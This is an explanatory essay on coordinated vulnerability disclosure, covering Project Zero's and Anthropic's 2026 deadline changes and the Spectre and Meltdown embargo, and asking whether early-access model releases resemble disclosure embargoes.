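# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure embargoes as a template for AI capability release

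## How software flaws are disclosed, and why they are first kept secret

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the usual way of handling a security flaw found in another party's software or hardware. The finder reports the flaw privately to the people who can fix it, and everyone who knows about it keeps it secret while the fix is written. The details are published later, on an agreed or fixed date. This period of secrecy is called an embargo. Since April 2026, AI developers have applied the same idea to whole models, releasing a model that is good at finding flaws to selected defenders first and to everyone else later. Whether this works for models depends on why embargoes work for single flaws and how often they fail.

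### The basic terms

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that lets an attacker do something they should not be able to do. The usual reference work is *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. It defines the term a little more widely, to include bad configurations and unexpected interactions between systems as well as programming errors.

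An exploit is working code, or a method, that uses a vulnerability. A flaw can exist in a program for years before anyone has an exploit for it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet, especially one that attackers already use. The name refers to the zero days defenders have had to deal with it.

The fix is usually a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw. The vendor, the company that makes the product, writes the patch. For open-source software, that job belongs to the maintainers, the often unpaid developers who look after a project. The people who run the software then have to install the patch, and the time between release and installation is called the patch gap. A coordinator is a third party that helps finders and vendors reach each other and agree on dates. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a flaw's public serial number. For example,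 CVE-2014-0160 is Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL.

### One flaw from discovery to publication

Suppose a company makes file server software that 10,000 organizations use. A researcher finds a flaw in it that would let a stranger read the stored files.

| Day | Step | Who knows | Who is exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Discovery | The researcher, and any attacker who got there earlier | All 10,000 organizations |
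| 1 | Private report | Also the vendor's security team | All 10,000 |
| 4 | Confirmation | Also the programmers who will fix it | All 10,000 |
| 5–44 | Fix | Also testers, perhaps a coordinator | All 10,000 |
| 45 | Release | Potentially anyone who studies the patch | Everyone who has not installed it yet |
| 45–75 | Installation | A growing number of outsiders | 3,000 organizations by day 75 |
| 75 | Publication of full details | Everyone | The same 3,000 |

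The servers were exposed before the researcher looked at them, so her discovery changes only who knows about the flaw. She describes it in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it and sends the report through the channel on the vendor's website. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, advises vendors to acknowledge a report within a set time, such as two or three business days, and to promise not to pursue researchers who act in good faith. CISA wrote the guidance with the National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

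An analyst at the vendor then reproduces the flaw and ranks it against the other reports in the queue. The flaw gets a CVE identifier, and the programmers start on a patch. CISA wants them to look for other flaws of the same kind and to let the researcher check the patch. Testing can take much of the forty days, since a patch that breaks the server would hurt the customers who install it promptly.

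The patch's release on day 45 is dangerous for customers who are slow to install it. An attacker who knew nothing of the flaw the day before can now compare the patched program with the old one, which programmers call diffing, and the difference often reveals the flaw. Customers are far less likely to install a patch that doesn't mention security, according to a passage of the CERT guide that CISA quotes, so the vendor normally publishes a short advisory with it, giving the affected versions, the severity and the remedy. In this example the researcher holds back her technical write-up for another thirty days so that more customers can install the patch first. Other finders publish everything on the day of release.

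### Should anyone keep flaws secret?

People in computer security have defended three positions on disclosing flaws. The first is permanent secrecy. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, some finders tell nobody, hoping that attackers will never find the flaw on their own. It is hard to know how well this works, because the flaws stay hidden. A better argument for secrecy is that disclosure may do little to improve software. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), which treats the release of AI models as a strategic game, cites work by Eric Rescorla, who found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws makes software substantially better. If a program has so many flaws that removing one barely affects an attacker's chances, disclosing it does little for the software and leaves customers who are slow to install the fix worse off.

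The opposite position is immediate full disclosure, which means publishing everything about a flaw, often including a working exploit, with little or no warning to the vendor. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a "Damned Good Idea"* (2007), argued that secrecy rests on two false assumptions: that attackers cannot find flaws for themselves, and that companies will spend money to fix flaws nobody has heard of. A flaw harms users far more than it harms the vendor, so the vendor treats it as a public relations problem, which it becomes only when the public learns of it. By Schneier's account, researchers first reported flaws privately, and vendors ignored them or threatened to sue. Researchers then announced that flaws existed without giving details, and vendors dismissed them as theoretical. Vendors released patches only once researchers published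 the full details.

In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), Scott Culp argued against publishing exploits. He managed Microsoft's security response center, so he had a stake in the matter, but he also had evidence. Five worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) had done billions of dollars of damage in the preceding year. All five exploited flaws for which someone had published step-by-step instructions, and some reused the published code, down to the file names. Vendors had patched the flaws beforehand, in some cases a year earlier, but few users had installed the patches. Culp argued that administrators didn't need the instructions, because they could apply a patch without knowing how the flaw worked, just as people take aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache.

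The two men are partly arguing about different things. The worms Culp cites are strong evidence against the claim that published exploits frighten users into patching. They are weak evidence against Schneier's claim about vendors, because the vendors in those cases had already released patches. Culp wanted finders to tell the vendor, wait for the patch, and then publish what users need to know without instructions for exploiting the flaw, so he was not arguing for permanent secrecy.

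That is more or less coordinated disclosure, the third position. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* calls it the best balance between the public's right to know about flaws in the products it uses and the danger of telling attackers before a remedy exists. Schneier accepts it too, but only as long as finders can still threaten full disclosure. A vendor that could count on the finder's silence would go back to ignoring reports. Finders therefore set disclosure deadlines, most commonly 90 days after the report, when they publish whether or not a fix exists.

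### Coordinators and the common date

The compromise also needs someone who knows whom to contact. In November 1988 a self-replicating program, the Internet worm, invaded many defense and research computers, and an informal network of Internet users had to deal with it, according to the National Academies' *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams*. In December the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced a standing body for such emergencies, the Computer Emergency Response Team, with its Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon. DARPA (1988) explained that no single organization could keep enough expertise in house to respond alone. It also made the center a focal point for identifying and repairing vulnerabilities.

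That second task turned an emergency service into a go-between. By March 1990, according to Bridge's *CERT* (1990), an article in the host institute's magazine, the center took calls around the clock, received reports of flaws and fixes as well as break-ins, worked with vendors, and could draw on more than 600 contacts in industry, government and research. Most of the incidents it handled happened because sites had lax password policies or had not applied known fixes, so the patch gap already existed then.

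A coordinator is useful when a flaw affects many vendors at once. The file server above had one vendor, but much software contains code from elsewhere. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), distinguishes upstream vendors, who supply a component, from downstream vendors, who build it into their own products. Red Hat and SuSE, which both build on Linux, are peers. If Red Hat releases a fix on Monday for a flaw in the shared code, an attacker can study the fix and attack SuSE's customers, who have nothing to install until SuSE releases its own. An embargo with a common date prevents this by making the first vendor wait for the others.

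In *Response Pacing and Synchronization*, CERT/CC asks whether Vendor A's customers should stay vulnerable because Vendor B is slow, or Vendor B's customers should face extra risk because Vendor A was quick. It sees no single right answer. In practice, fast vendors hold back because a vendor that repeatedly releases early will probably be left out of future embargoes. Coordinators sometimes withhold notice from a vendor they cannot trust to cooperate, which protects the embargo but leaves that vendor's customers at greater risk.

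Large embargoes also leak. Any participant can end one, by accident or on purpose, and CERT/CC warns that the chance of failure grows dramatically with each added party. In a hypothetical case where each participant independently has a 99 percent chance of keeping the secret, ten participants will all keep it about 90 percent of the time, and fifty only about 60 percent. CERT/CC therefore suggests shorter embargoes for larger cases, but it also observes that larger cases take longer to fix. It is hard to see how to keep an embargo short while allowing enough time for the fix.

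Heartbleed's disclosure went wrong in a related way. Google and the security firm Codenomicon found the flaw independently at around the same time. The OpenSSL team suspected a leak when it received the second report, and quickly made the flaw public. According to CERT/CC's *Independent Discovery*, more fixes might have been ready by then with better coordination.

### When secrecy helps defenders

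An attacker has less to do than a defender. The attacker must find the flaw, write an exploit and strike. The defender must find the same flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it, and then wait for thousands of other people to install it. If both start on the same day the attacker will usually finish first, and an embargo is meant to make up for this with a head start. Landolt and colleagues name three conditions under which it does:

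1. Attackers do not already know the flaw.
2. The fix arrives before attackers rediscover the flaw, that is, find it independently during the embargo.
3. Turning the published fix into an exploit takes longer than installing it.

In the file server example, if an attacker already had the flaw on day 0, the 45 days of silence protected nobody and kept customers from taking stopgap measures such as disconnecting the server. If an attacker found it on day 20, customers spent 25 days exposed to someone who could use the flaw, with no patch and no warning. The last condition concerns how long it takes to work back from the patch to an exploit. If it takes six weeks, the attacker is ready on day 87, when at least 7,000 of the 10,000 organizations are safe. If it takes one day, nearly all of them are still vulnerable.

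Nobody running an embargo can verify the first condition, because a careful attacker leaves few traces. Participants have to rely on signs instead. According to CERT/CC, evidence of real attacks is usually a strong reason to publish sooner. A second report of the same flaw is a weaker sign. It suggests the flaw is easy to find, but the two reports may not be independent, because researchers talk to one another and look in the same places.

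The other two conditions have become harder to meet. In *Policy and Disclosure*, written for Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, Natalie Silvanovich (2026) reported in November that language models have made it more likely that several parties will find the same bug. They have also shortened the time from patch to exploit so much that she now treats it as roughly zero. Landolt and colleagues say it has fallen from days or weeks to hours. Silvanovich still sees some short-term benefit in embargoes, because vendors need time to get faster, but by her account that benefit is shrinking.

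### What it would mean to embargo a model

An AI capability release is the point at which a developer lets outsiders use a model that can do something earlier models could not. The capability at issue here is finding flaws and writing exploits and patches. It is useful to both sides, since the maintainer who wants to fix a flaw and the attacker who wants to use it begin with the same search. (Reporting flaws in AI systems themselves is a separate matter.)

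A developer keeps more control over a hosted model than over an open-weight one. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a partner controls, and users send it requests and get answers back. The developer can therefore choose who has access, watch for misuse, block certain requests and close the service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model), run the model on their own machines and retrain it to weaken its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copies, so an open-weight release is about as final as publishing an exploit.

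A model embargo would then be an early-access window, when only selected defenders can use the model, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing from April 2026. Landolt and colleagues use "embargo" for a different policy, full withholding, in which the developer keeps the model from both defenders and attackers. Full withholding gives defenders no head start, because both sides keep using the previous generation of models.

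The analogy between an early-access window for an AI model and an embargo on a single flaw is imperfect. An ordinary embargo keeps a fact about one product secret, and a patch eventually makes that fact harmless to anyone who installs it. During an early-access window, the developer restricts use of the model, though its existence may be public. No patch removes the model's abilities when the window closes, so defenders can only use the time to find and fix flaws in their own software. Any flaw they leave unfixed remains for later users of the model to find. A rival developer may also release an equally capable model, which is the counterpart of someone else rediscovering a flaw. If that model is open-weight, nobody can undo the release.

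The cases therefore need to show whether defenders can find and fix enough flaws, and install enough of the fixes, to be safer when the window closes, and whether they can do this before attackers get the same capability from someone else.

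## Fixed disclosure deadlines at Google Project Zero and Anthropic

When a disclosure deadline expires without a fix, users may be worse off than if the finder had kept quiet. Finders accept that risk to make vendors work faster. Google's Project Zero, which has looked for flaws in widely used products since 2014, has kept detailed public records of how vendors respond.

### Why publish a flaw that has no fix?

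Before adopting fixed deadlines, Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade. Project Zero (2019, since updated) explains that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Vendors had reason to hurry because they and the finder were often not the only ones who knew of a flaw. Project Zero regularly found that attackers were already using flaws it had just discovered. Google (2015) also argued that attackers invest considerably more in finding flaws than defenders do, so the most capable attackers often know of a flaw in a popular product before anyone reports it.

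The threat to publish works only if the finder sometimes carries it out. By July 2025, Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published 95 of them while users had no patch. Google had extended the deadline in only 10 cases. The Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws got 216 days, and four flaws in Exynos phone modems got between 136 and 174.

According to Project Zero, publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers in the short run. Breaking into a phone or a browser usually takes an exploit chain, which is several flaws used in sequence, and a typical Project Zero report covers just one. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the chain could usually find a substitute for the published flaw. The patch also tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline. This defense depends on flaws rarely being published before they are fixed and on few people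 being able to turn a report into a working attack. Language models have since made that skill much less scarce, and shorter deadlines could make it common for flaws to be published unfixed.

### From 90 days to 90+30

Under the original rule, Project Zero published a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the vendor, or sooner if the vendor released a fix. On January 11, 2015, it published a flaw in how Windows handles user profiles at login, along with sample code. Microsoft had scheduled a fix for January 13, and Google apparently knew this (Naked Security, 2015).

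Microsoft normally releases security fixes on one day a month, known as Patch Tuesday. Chris Betz, a senior director at its security response center, wrote in Microsoft's *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015) that the company had asked Google to wait until Patch Tuesday, and that Google's refusal felt less like principle than a "gotcha" at customers' expense. He also argued from experience that attackers exploit almost none of the privately reported flaws before a fix comes out, but far more of those published before a fix. He gave no figures, and the comparison is skewed because defenders often fail to notice attacks on unannounced flaws.

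Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015) replied that Microsoft had forced a self-serving disclosure policy on the industry ten years earlier, when it dominated the business, and was now complaining that Google did the same. That may be a fair point about Microsoft's motives, but it doesn't answer Betz's practical objection, and two more days of silence would have done users little harm.

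Google more or less conceded this a month later. In February 2015 it added a 14-day grace period for vendors that commit to a release date within that period, and moved deadlines off weekends and US public holidays. It also applied the 90-day rule to the rest of the company. Google called 90 days a middle-of-the-road choice. At the time, CERT/CC gave vendors 45 days, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, gave 120. CERT/CC described its deadline as a balance between the public's need to know and vendors' need for time, while the Zero Day Initiative stressed that published details help defenders protect users. Those reasons would support almost any deadline between 45 and 120 days.

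In their hurry to patch, some vendors fixed the symptom but not the cause, so attackers could revive an old exploit with a small change. In January 2020, Project Zero announced a one-year trial in which it would publish a flaw's details on day 90, however early the fix came (Willis, 2020). A vendor that patched on day 20 would then have 70 days to get the patch installed before outsiders saw the details. Willis hoped this would encourage faster patches and that vendors would use the time to look for related flaws.

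TechRadar's *Google Project Zero will give companies more time before disclosing security flaws* reported that Willis saw few significant shifts in how quickly vendors patched, and that vendors kept complaining that details came out before most users had installed the fix. Vendors seem to respond more to a deadline than to a reward for patching before it.

In 2021 Project Zero therefore gave users a separate period to install patches. Under the "90+30" policy, vendors had 90 days to release a patch, and the team published the details 30 days after the release, so a flaw patched on day 40 was disclosed on day 70. If the vendor had no patch by day 90 and no grace period, the team published the details that day. For flaws already under attack, the deadline was seven days, and the team allowed three more on request (Willis, 2021).

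Project Zero's next addition, in July 2025, addressed the delay between a vendor fixing a flaw and other companies passing the fix on to users. A chip maker, for example, may fix its driver months before the phone makers that use it release the fix. Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero would publish the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, so that companies using the product could watch for the fix. The notice would leave out technical details to avoid helping attackers.

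That was a reasonable judgment in 2025, but the distinction has become less clear. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes fixing a flaw in a web library for the programming language OCaml. Minutes after he proposed the fix in public, strangers were probing his server for that flaw. He then found that his own AI agents could work out the exploit from a rough idea of the flaw. Project Zero's notices contain less than that. "Apple, Image Codecs" gives no hint of what kind of mistake to look for, though it does narrow down where to point a model.

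### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

By February 2015, vendors had fixed 154 flaws reported by Project Zero, 85 percent of them within the 90-day deadline. Of the 73 flaws both reported and fixed since October 1, 2014, 95 percent met the deadline. The second figure overstates how well vendors met the deadline because it excludes flaws still unfixed in February.

In the later, longer record, which runs from February 2015 to July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days, again 85 percent. They fixed another 238 during the grace period, and Project Zero published the remaining 60, or 3 percent, without a patch.

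Schoen (2022), also of Project Zero, examined how long vendors took to fix flaws, using 376 reports from 2019 to 2021. The average fell from 67 days in 2019 (199 fixed flaws) to 54 in 2020 (87) and 52 in 2021 (63). Only one flaw missed its deadline and grace period in 2021. But much of the drop comes from a catch-all group of smaller vendors, whose average fell from 63 days to 29, and Schoen warns that the team may have looked at different products. For Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux together, the average falls only from 68 days to 62 when each is weighted by its 2019 share of the reports.

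None of this evidence includes a control group. The strongest evidence is the contrast with the decade before deadlines, when many fixes took over six months. Project Zero also credits its policy with getting one vendor to release security updates twice as often. I expect other finders would see smaller effects, since vendors know that Project Zero's reports are reliable and that the team will publish.

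Project Zero concedes that some vendors also prioritize its reports over those without deadlines. Part of the gain may therefore come from leaving flaws reported by others unfixed for longer.

### Project Zero's change of November 2026

On November 13, 2026, Silvanovich replaced 90+30 with a rule the team calls "Full X", under which Project Zero publishes X days after its report. X is 90 for now, and will fall to 60 on February 2, 2027 and 30 on January 3, 2028. The rule removes both the grace period and the 30 days for installing the patch. Under the 90-day deadline, if a vendor releases a patch on day 89, users have one day to install it before the details are published. The rule has the same structure as the 2020 trial, except that the deadline gets shorter over time.

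Publication also no longer depends on whether the vendor has fixed the flaw, though Project Zero will still track fixes and point out when one is missing. The team made this change because of its workload. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it often had to write to a vendor several times before they agreed that a flaw was fixed. Agreeing is harder when the vendor responds with something other than a patch, such as temporarily switching off the vulnerable part of the program. Both Project Zero and the vendors can automate a publication date that doesn't depend on a fix.

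Silvanovich argues for shorter periods because, in her view, language models have made rediscovery more frequent and exploitation of patches almost immediate. Vendors warned Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. They also expected to fix Project Zero's flaws ahead of worse ones from other finders, and thought that a vendor with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Phasing the change in gives vendors time to improve and a date they can aim for. It doesn't stop them from putting Project Zero's flaws ahead of worse ones, a problem that will probably grow as the deadlines get shorter unless other finders adopt similar ones.

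A few exceptions remain. Flaws under active attack still fall under Google's seven-day rule. Project Zero may publish early if someone else has already made the details public, and it will do so if the vendor asks. It will also still grant rare extensions like those for Spectre and Meltdown.

Microsoft's January 2015 complaint applies even more strongly to a 30-day deadline without a grace period. Patch Tuesdays are four or five weeks apart, so a flaw reported just after one can reach its deadline before the next.

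As of November 3, 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 74 reports from that year that were at least 60 days old, and vendors had fixed 32 of them (43 percent) within 60 days. Of the 84 reports at least 30 days old, they had fixed 18 (21 percent) within 30 days. Six reports were overdue, five of them concerning Google's own Android and Pixel products. All these vendors were working to a 90-day deadline, so they may well speed up when the deadline gets shorter. But to meet a 30-day deadline as often as they have met the 90-day one, they would have to fix about four times as large a share of flaws within 30 days.

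### Anthropic's change three days later

Anthropic uses its Claude models to find flaws in open-source software. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, published on November 16, 2026, cut the company's 90-day disclosure period to 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 days for all others. The new periods apply to reports Anthropic sends from January 1, 2027. Once a patch is available, Anthropic will wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45. If a maintainer doesn't answer, it will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. The period for flaws under active attack stays at seven days.

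Anthropic's reasons resemble Silvanovich's. The old periods rested on the assumption that people wrote fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw. Anthropic now sees flaws rediscovered more often as models improve, and models can help write the fixes. It makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. The policy does not cover AI findings that no human has reviewed. Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to those findings.

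The rules produce different dates for the same serious flaw, depending on when the vendor patches it:

| Rule | Patch on day 20 | Patch on day 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project Zero, 90+30 (2021–2026) | Details on day 50 | Details on day 80 |
| Project Zero, Full 90 (now) | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, Full 60 (from February 2027) | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Project Zero, Full 30 (from January 2028) | Day 30 | Day 30, before the patch |
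| Anthropic, serious flaw (from January 2027) | Day 50 | Day 30, before the patch |

Project Zero has abolished rollout time in principle, but until 2028 it gives a vendor that patches on day 20 more time before disclosure than Anthropic does. Anthropic is much stricter with a vendor that needs 50 days to patch.

### Should serious flaws get less time?

Silvanovich rejects severity as a basis for deadlines. She argues that a flaw's severity affects what attackers can do with it, but not how likely they are to find it. That is true, but the expected harm depends on both. A serious flaw does more damage for each day it stays unfixed, and more if the finder publishes it without a fix. If maintainers had unlimited time, these effects would roughly cancel and severity would hardly matter for the deadline. Since their time is limited, a shorter deadline for serious flaws gives them a reason to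 fix those first.

Project Zero has less need to set priorities this way. It reports only serious flaws, so its reports vary less in severity than Anthropic's, and arguing with vendors over ratings would bring back the negotiations it wants to end. Many of Anthropic's reports go to open-source projects with few staff.

The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, have instead dropped embargoes for less severe flaws. Since October 2026 they have asked people to post reports of low and medium severity directly in the project's public tracker. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, supports this because secrecy takes so much work. A volunteer preparing a secret fix can't use the public code repository or its automated tests, can't ask the community for a review, and has to remember who knows what about each flaw. That effort may be worthwhile for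 a flaw that could do real damage, but not for hundreds of minor ones. Bressers admits that public reports will cause new problems and calls his expectations speculation.

Anthropic gives minor flaws its longest embargo, while curl gives them its shortest. The policies are compatible because 45 days is the longest Anthropic will normally wait, and maintainers can publish sooner. But curl's choice suggests that some maintainers would rather have less secrecy than more time when a flaw is minor.

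### Does rollout time still protect anyone?

Silvanovich thinks that withholding details after a patch achieves nothing and may give users a false sense of secrecy. Madhavapeddy's experience supports her, since the probes reached his server within minutes of the public fix. But she calls instant exploitation an imperfect model of attackers, and some delay may remain because an attacker has to choose which patches to study and check that the resulting exploit works. Filippo Valsorda, a former head of security for the programming language Go, suspects that attackers have the same trouble as defenders in telling real flaws from false alarms. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he nonetheless concludes that embargoes matter much less than they did. An attacker who has a detailed report from a trusted finder doesn't need to work out whether the flaw is real. Withholding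 the report for 30 days probably still hinders weaker attackers but does little against the best ones.

That delay also hurts defenders, who use the details to check whether a fix works, detect attacks and decide which patches to install first. They have told Project Zero that they want more information.

Installation is also slow for reasons that no disclosure date can change. Red Hat's *Beyond automation* describes the aftermath of Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that became public in spring 2026. Red Hat released its first fix on May 4, and by noon on May 12 customers had opened 1,132 support cases. Some customers depended on old applications that tend to break after an update. They need more time, but withholding details gives them more only if attackers need those details. In CX Today's *Anthropic Exposes the Enterprise Patch Gap as Exploitation Hits “Minus Seven Days”*, Vincent Danen of Red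 Hat says that if attackers strike a week before a flaw becomes public, the patch almost doesn't matter, and users depend on firewalls, access controls and other layers of defense.

### All at once or in stages?

Project Zero is taking nearly fourteen months to move to a 30-day disclosure deadline, while Anthropic gave maintainers about six weeks' notice. Anthropic's confidence rests partly on models' help with fixes, but writing the fix was often not what took longest. In Schoen's figures for 75 flaws in three open-source browsers, developers took 9 days on average to publish a patch in the source code and another 37 to release a version that contained it, so even an instant patch would have saved only about a fifth of the time.

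Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, estimates that curl's maintainers need hours to days to assess each report, and longer for better reports. Once they have confirmed a flaw, they can usually fix it quickly, so a suggested patch saves them little effort. Anthropic's promises to have people review its reports and to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending many of them probably help more.

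Some open-source developers consider 30 days feasible. *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports that GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 in July 2026. By November 2, however, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for only 629, though some of the others were not yet due. It has also given maintainers another 30 days on serious reports that had already passed the old deadline. If a large share of reports go unfixed at 30 days, Project Zero's old argument that publishing a handful of unfixed flaws does little harm will no longer apply.

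The right length for a deadline depends mainly on how soon attackers find the same flaw, and neither organization has published a rediscovery rate. Many signs suggest that rediscovery is common. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Lang, 2026) reported duplicate findings at Red Hat in April, and Stenberg sees them at curl, where several people run the same tools. Duplicates show that an attacker with a similar model could find the flaw, but not how often one has done so by day 30 or day 60. Given that uncertainty, Project Zero's gradual schedule seems safer for vendors whose fixes pass through several companies. Anthropic's quicker start is easier to defend for projects that can release a fix as soon as they have confirmed it.

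### Red Hat's case against letting speed rule

A few weeks before either change, Red Hat had argued against putting speed first. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, wrote on October 26 that AI's speed at finding flaws and creating exploits "cannot trump the need for a human- (and trust-) driven process". ("Vulnpocalypse" is a nickname for the flood of flaws that AI has uncovered.) MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) makes the same case in Spanish. After a flaw is found, specialists still have to confirm it, judge its real impact, develop a reliable fix and advise the people who run the software. Researchers, open-source projects, engineers and users have to coordinate and trust one another to do this.

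Red Hat has a commercial interest here because customers pay it for tested fixes and advice. It has also been more critical of secrecy in the past. Red Hat's *The hidden costs of embargoes* (2015) criticized embargoes for leaving the open-source community little or no part in fixing flaws, and called for a more open process. Still, Stenberg's hours of assessment and Red Hat's own support cases show that the work Red Hat describes is real, and a shorter deadline does not provide more people to do it.

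The argument supports longer embargoes less well, because taking time to coordinate carefully doesn't slow down an outsider who finds the same flaw with the same model. If rediscovery is as common as Anthropic and Project Zero believe, extra weeks of secrecy would give engineers more time to test a fix while attackers used the flaw against customers who didn't yet know about it.

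## The Spectre and Meltdown embargo

Coordination is hardest when many companies have to fix the same flaw. Spectre and Meltdown, the processor flaws for which Project Zero made its longest exception, affected almost every computer in use. For seven months, dozens of companies prepared fixes while most of their customers and many of their competitors did not know about the flaws. Art Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, told the US Senate afterwards that disclosure between one finder and one vendor was largely a solved problem, but disclosure among many vendors was not (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018).

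### Why no company could fix them alone

A computer runs many programs at once, and its processor has to stop each one from reading memory that belongs to another program or to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Processors also save time by guessing which instructions will come next and carrying them out early, a technique called speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, or the program had no right to the data, the processor discards the result. But some traces remain in the cache, a small store of fast memory, and a program can use them to infer the data by timing how long memory takes to read.

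Meltdown let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory, which can contain passwords and encryption keys. According to Communications of the ACM, it affected most Intel processors and some Arm designs, but apparently none from AMD. Spectre, which affected all three companies' designs, let an attacker trick another program into leaking its own data. In both cases the attacker first had to run code on the victim's machine. That is easy on shared cloud servers, where strangers rent space on the same processor, and in web browsers, which run code from the sites people visit.

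Only new processors could remove most of these flaws for good. Until then, each layer of the computer needed its own protection. Chip makers had to write new microcode, the low-level instructions that a processor loads when it starts. Operating system developers had to separate the kernel's memory from that of ordinary programs, and browser makers had to make the attack harder to run from a website. Cloud companies then had to install the fixes and restart their machines. Intel sells processors rather than finished computers, so it relied on computer makers to deliver its microcode. Arm licenses its designs to the companies that make the chips. The fixes also slowed computers down, and Manion warned that companies with busy servers might have to buy more.

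### How the secret came out

On June 1, 2017, Jann Horn of Project Zero emailed Intel, AMD and Arm. According to The Verge (2018), he asked each company to work out how far the flaw affected it and to notify any others that needed to know, but not to share information unnecessarily. He hadn't yet told the rest of Google, whose incident response team learned of the flaw in July. The fixes were not ready after 90 days, so Google moved the deadline to January 3, 2018 and then to January 9, a Patch Tuesday, according to a letter from AMD described in AppleInsider's *Intel failed to disclose Meltdown and Spectre to government*.

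Meanwhile, researchers at Graz University of Technology in Austria were getting close to the same discovery. By the middle of 2017 they had written a Linux patch called KAISER to stop a lesser leak of information from the kernel, without knowing that it would also help against Meltdown. Taipei Times (2018) reports that they became suspicious when Google, Amazon and Microsoft began contributing unexplained changes to Linux. On December 3 they had a working exploit and wrote to Intel. Nine days later Intel replied that it already knew and gave them the date when they could go public. Their rediscovery was not fully independent, because the insiders' preparations had led them to suspect that there was something to find.

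Others also noticed, because Linux developers work in public. The insiders could remove the explanatory comments from their patches, but they could not hide the patches. On December 18 Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, accepted a large change to how the kernel works with Intel-type processors. He did so outside the normal schedule, even though the change would probably slow computers down. Two days later Jonathan Corbet, a veteran of the Linux community, wrote that the work looked like a security patch that developers were preparing to meet a deadline.

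The most revealing clue came from an insider on December 26. The Linux patch treated AMD's processors as vulnerable and would have slowed them down, so an AMD engineer explained on a public mailing list why they didn't need it. He mentioned speculative references to memory, which showed outsiders where to look for the flaw.

On January 2, The Register's *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018) connected the AMD email with the Linux patches and the earlier research. Chris Williams, who wrote the article, later defended publishing it a week before the planned date by saying that anyone clever enough to exploit the flaw could probably have worked it out without him. On the morning of January 3, a researcher known as brainsmoke, who had signed no agreement and used the rumors as a guide, posted evidence that he had made the attack work. Google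 lifted the embargo that afternoon, six days early.

Outsiders deduced the flaw from the fix; no insider passed the report to the press. The embargo's strict limits on who could know did little to stop outsiders from working it out. Manion dates the first public information to November, and he thought a long embargo was unlikely to hold in a case of this size anyway.

### Who knew, and when

| Who | When they learned of the flaws | Time before publication |
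| --- | --- | --- |
| Intel, AMD and Arm | June 1, 2017 | 216 days |
| Companies that design their own processors on Arm's architecture | By June 11, 2017 | About 7 months |
| Some Linux kernel developers | Rumors from October 25, 2017 | 70 days |
| Lenovo, Alibaba and Huawei | Before publication, on dates that are not public | Unknown |
| FreeBSD, an open-source operating system | Late December 2017 | Two weeks at most |
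| DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company | The week of publication, without details | A few days at most |
| CERT/CC and US-CERT, the US government's emergency team | January 3, 2018 | None |

Arm's chief marketing officer, Joyce Kim, explains in *Testimony of Joyce Kim* (2018) that Arm quickly told the customers who design their own processors, because only they could determine whether those processors were vulnerable. Customers who use Arm's finished designs had nothing to investigate and could install what Arm gave them, so Arm waited until January to tell them.

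Intel's treatment of Linux is harder to defend. Kerner (2018), in *Linux Kernel Developer Criticizes Intel for Meltdown, Spectre Response*, reports a talk by Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel. He said that kernel developers heard only rumors in October, and only because another large operating-system vendor had pressed Intel to tell them. Intel then dealt separately with the Linux vendors Red Hat, SUSE and Canonical, and didn't let them talk to one another. Programmers who normally work together each produced a different solution. Intel didn't let them work together until the last week of December, so they had to work through their Christmas holidays.

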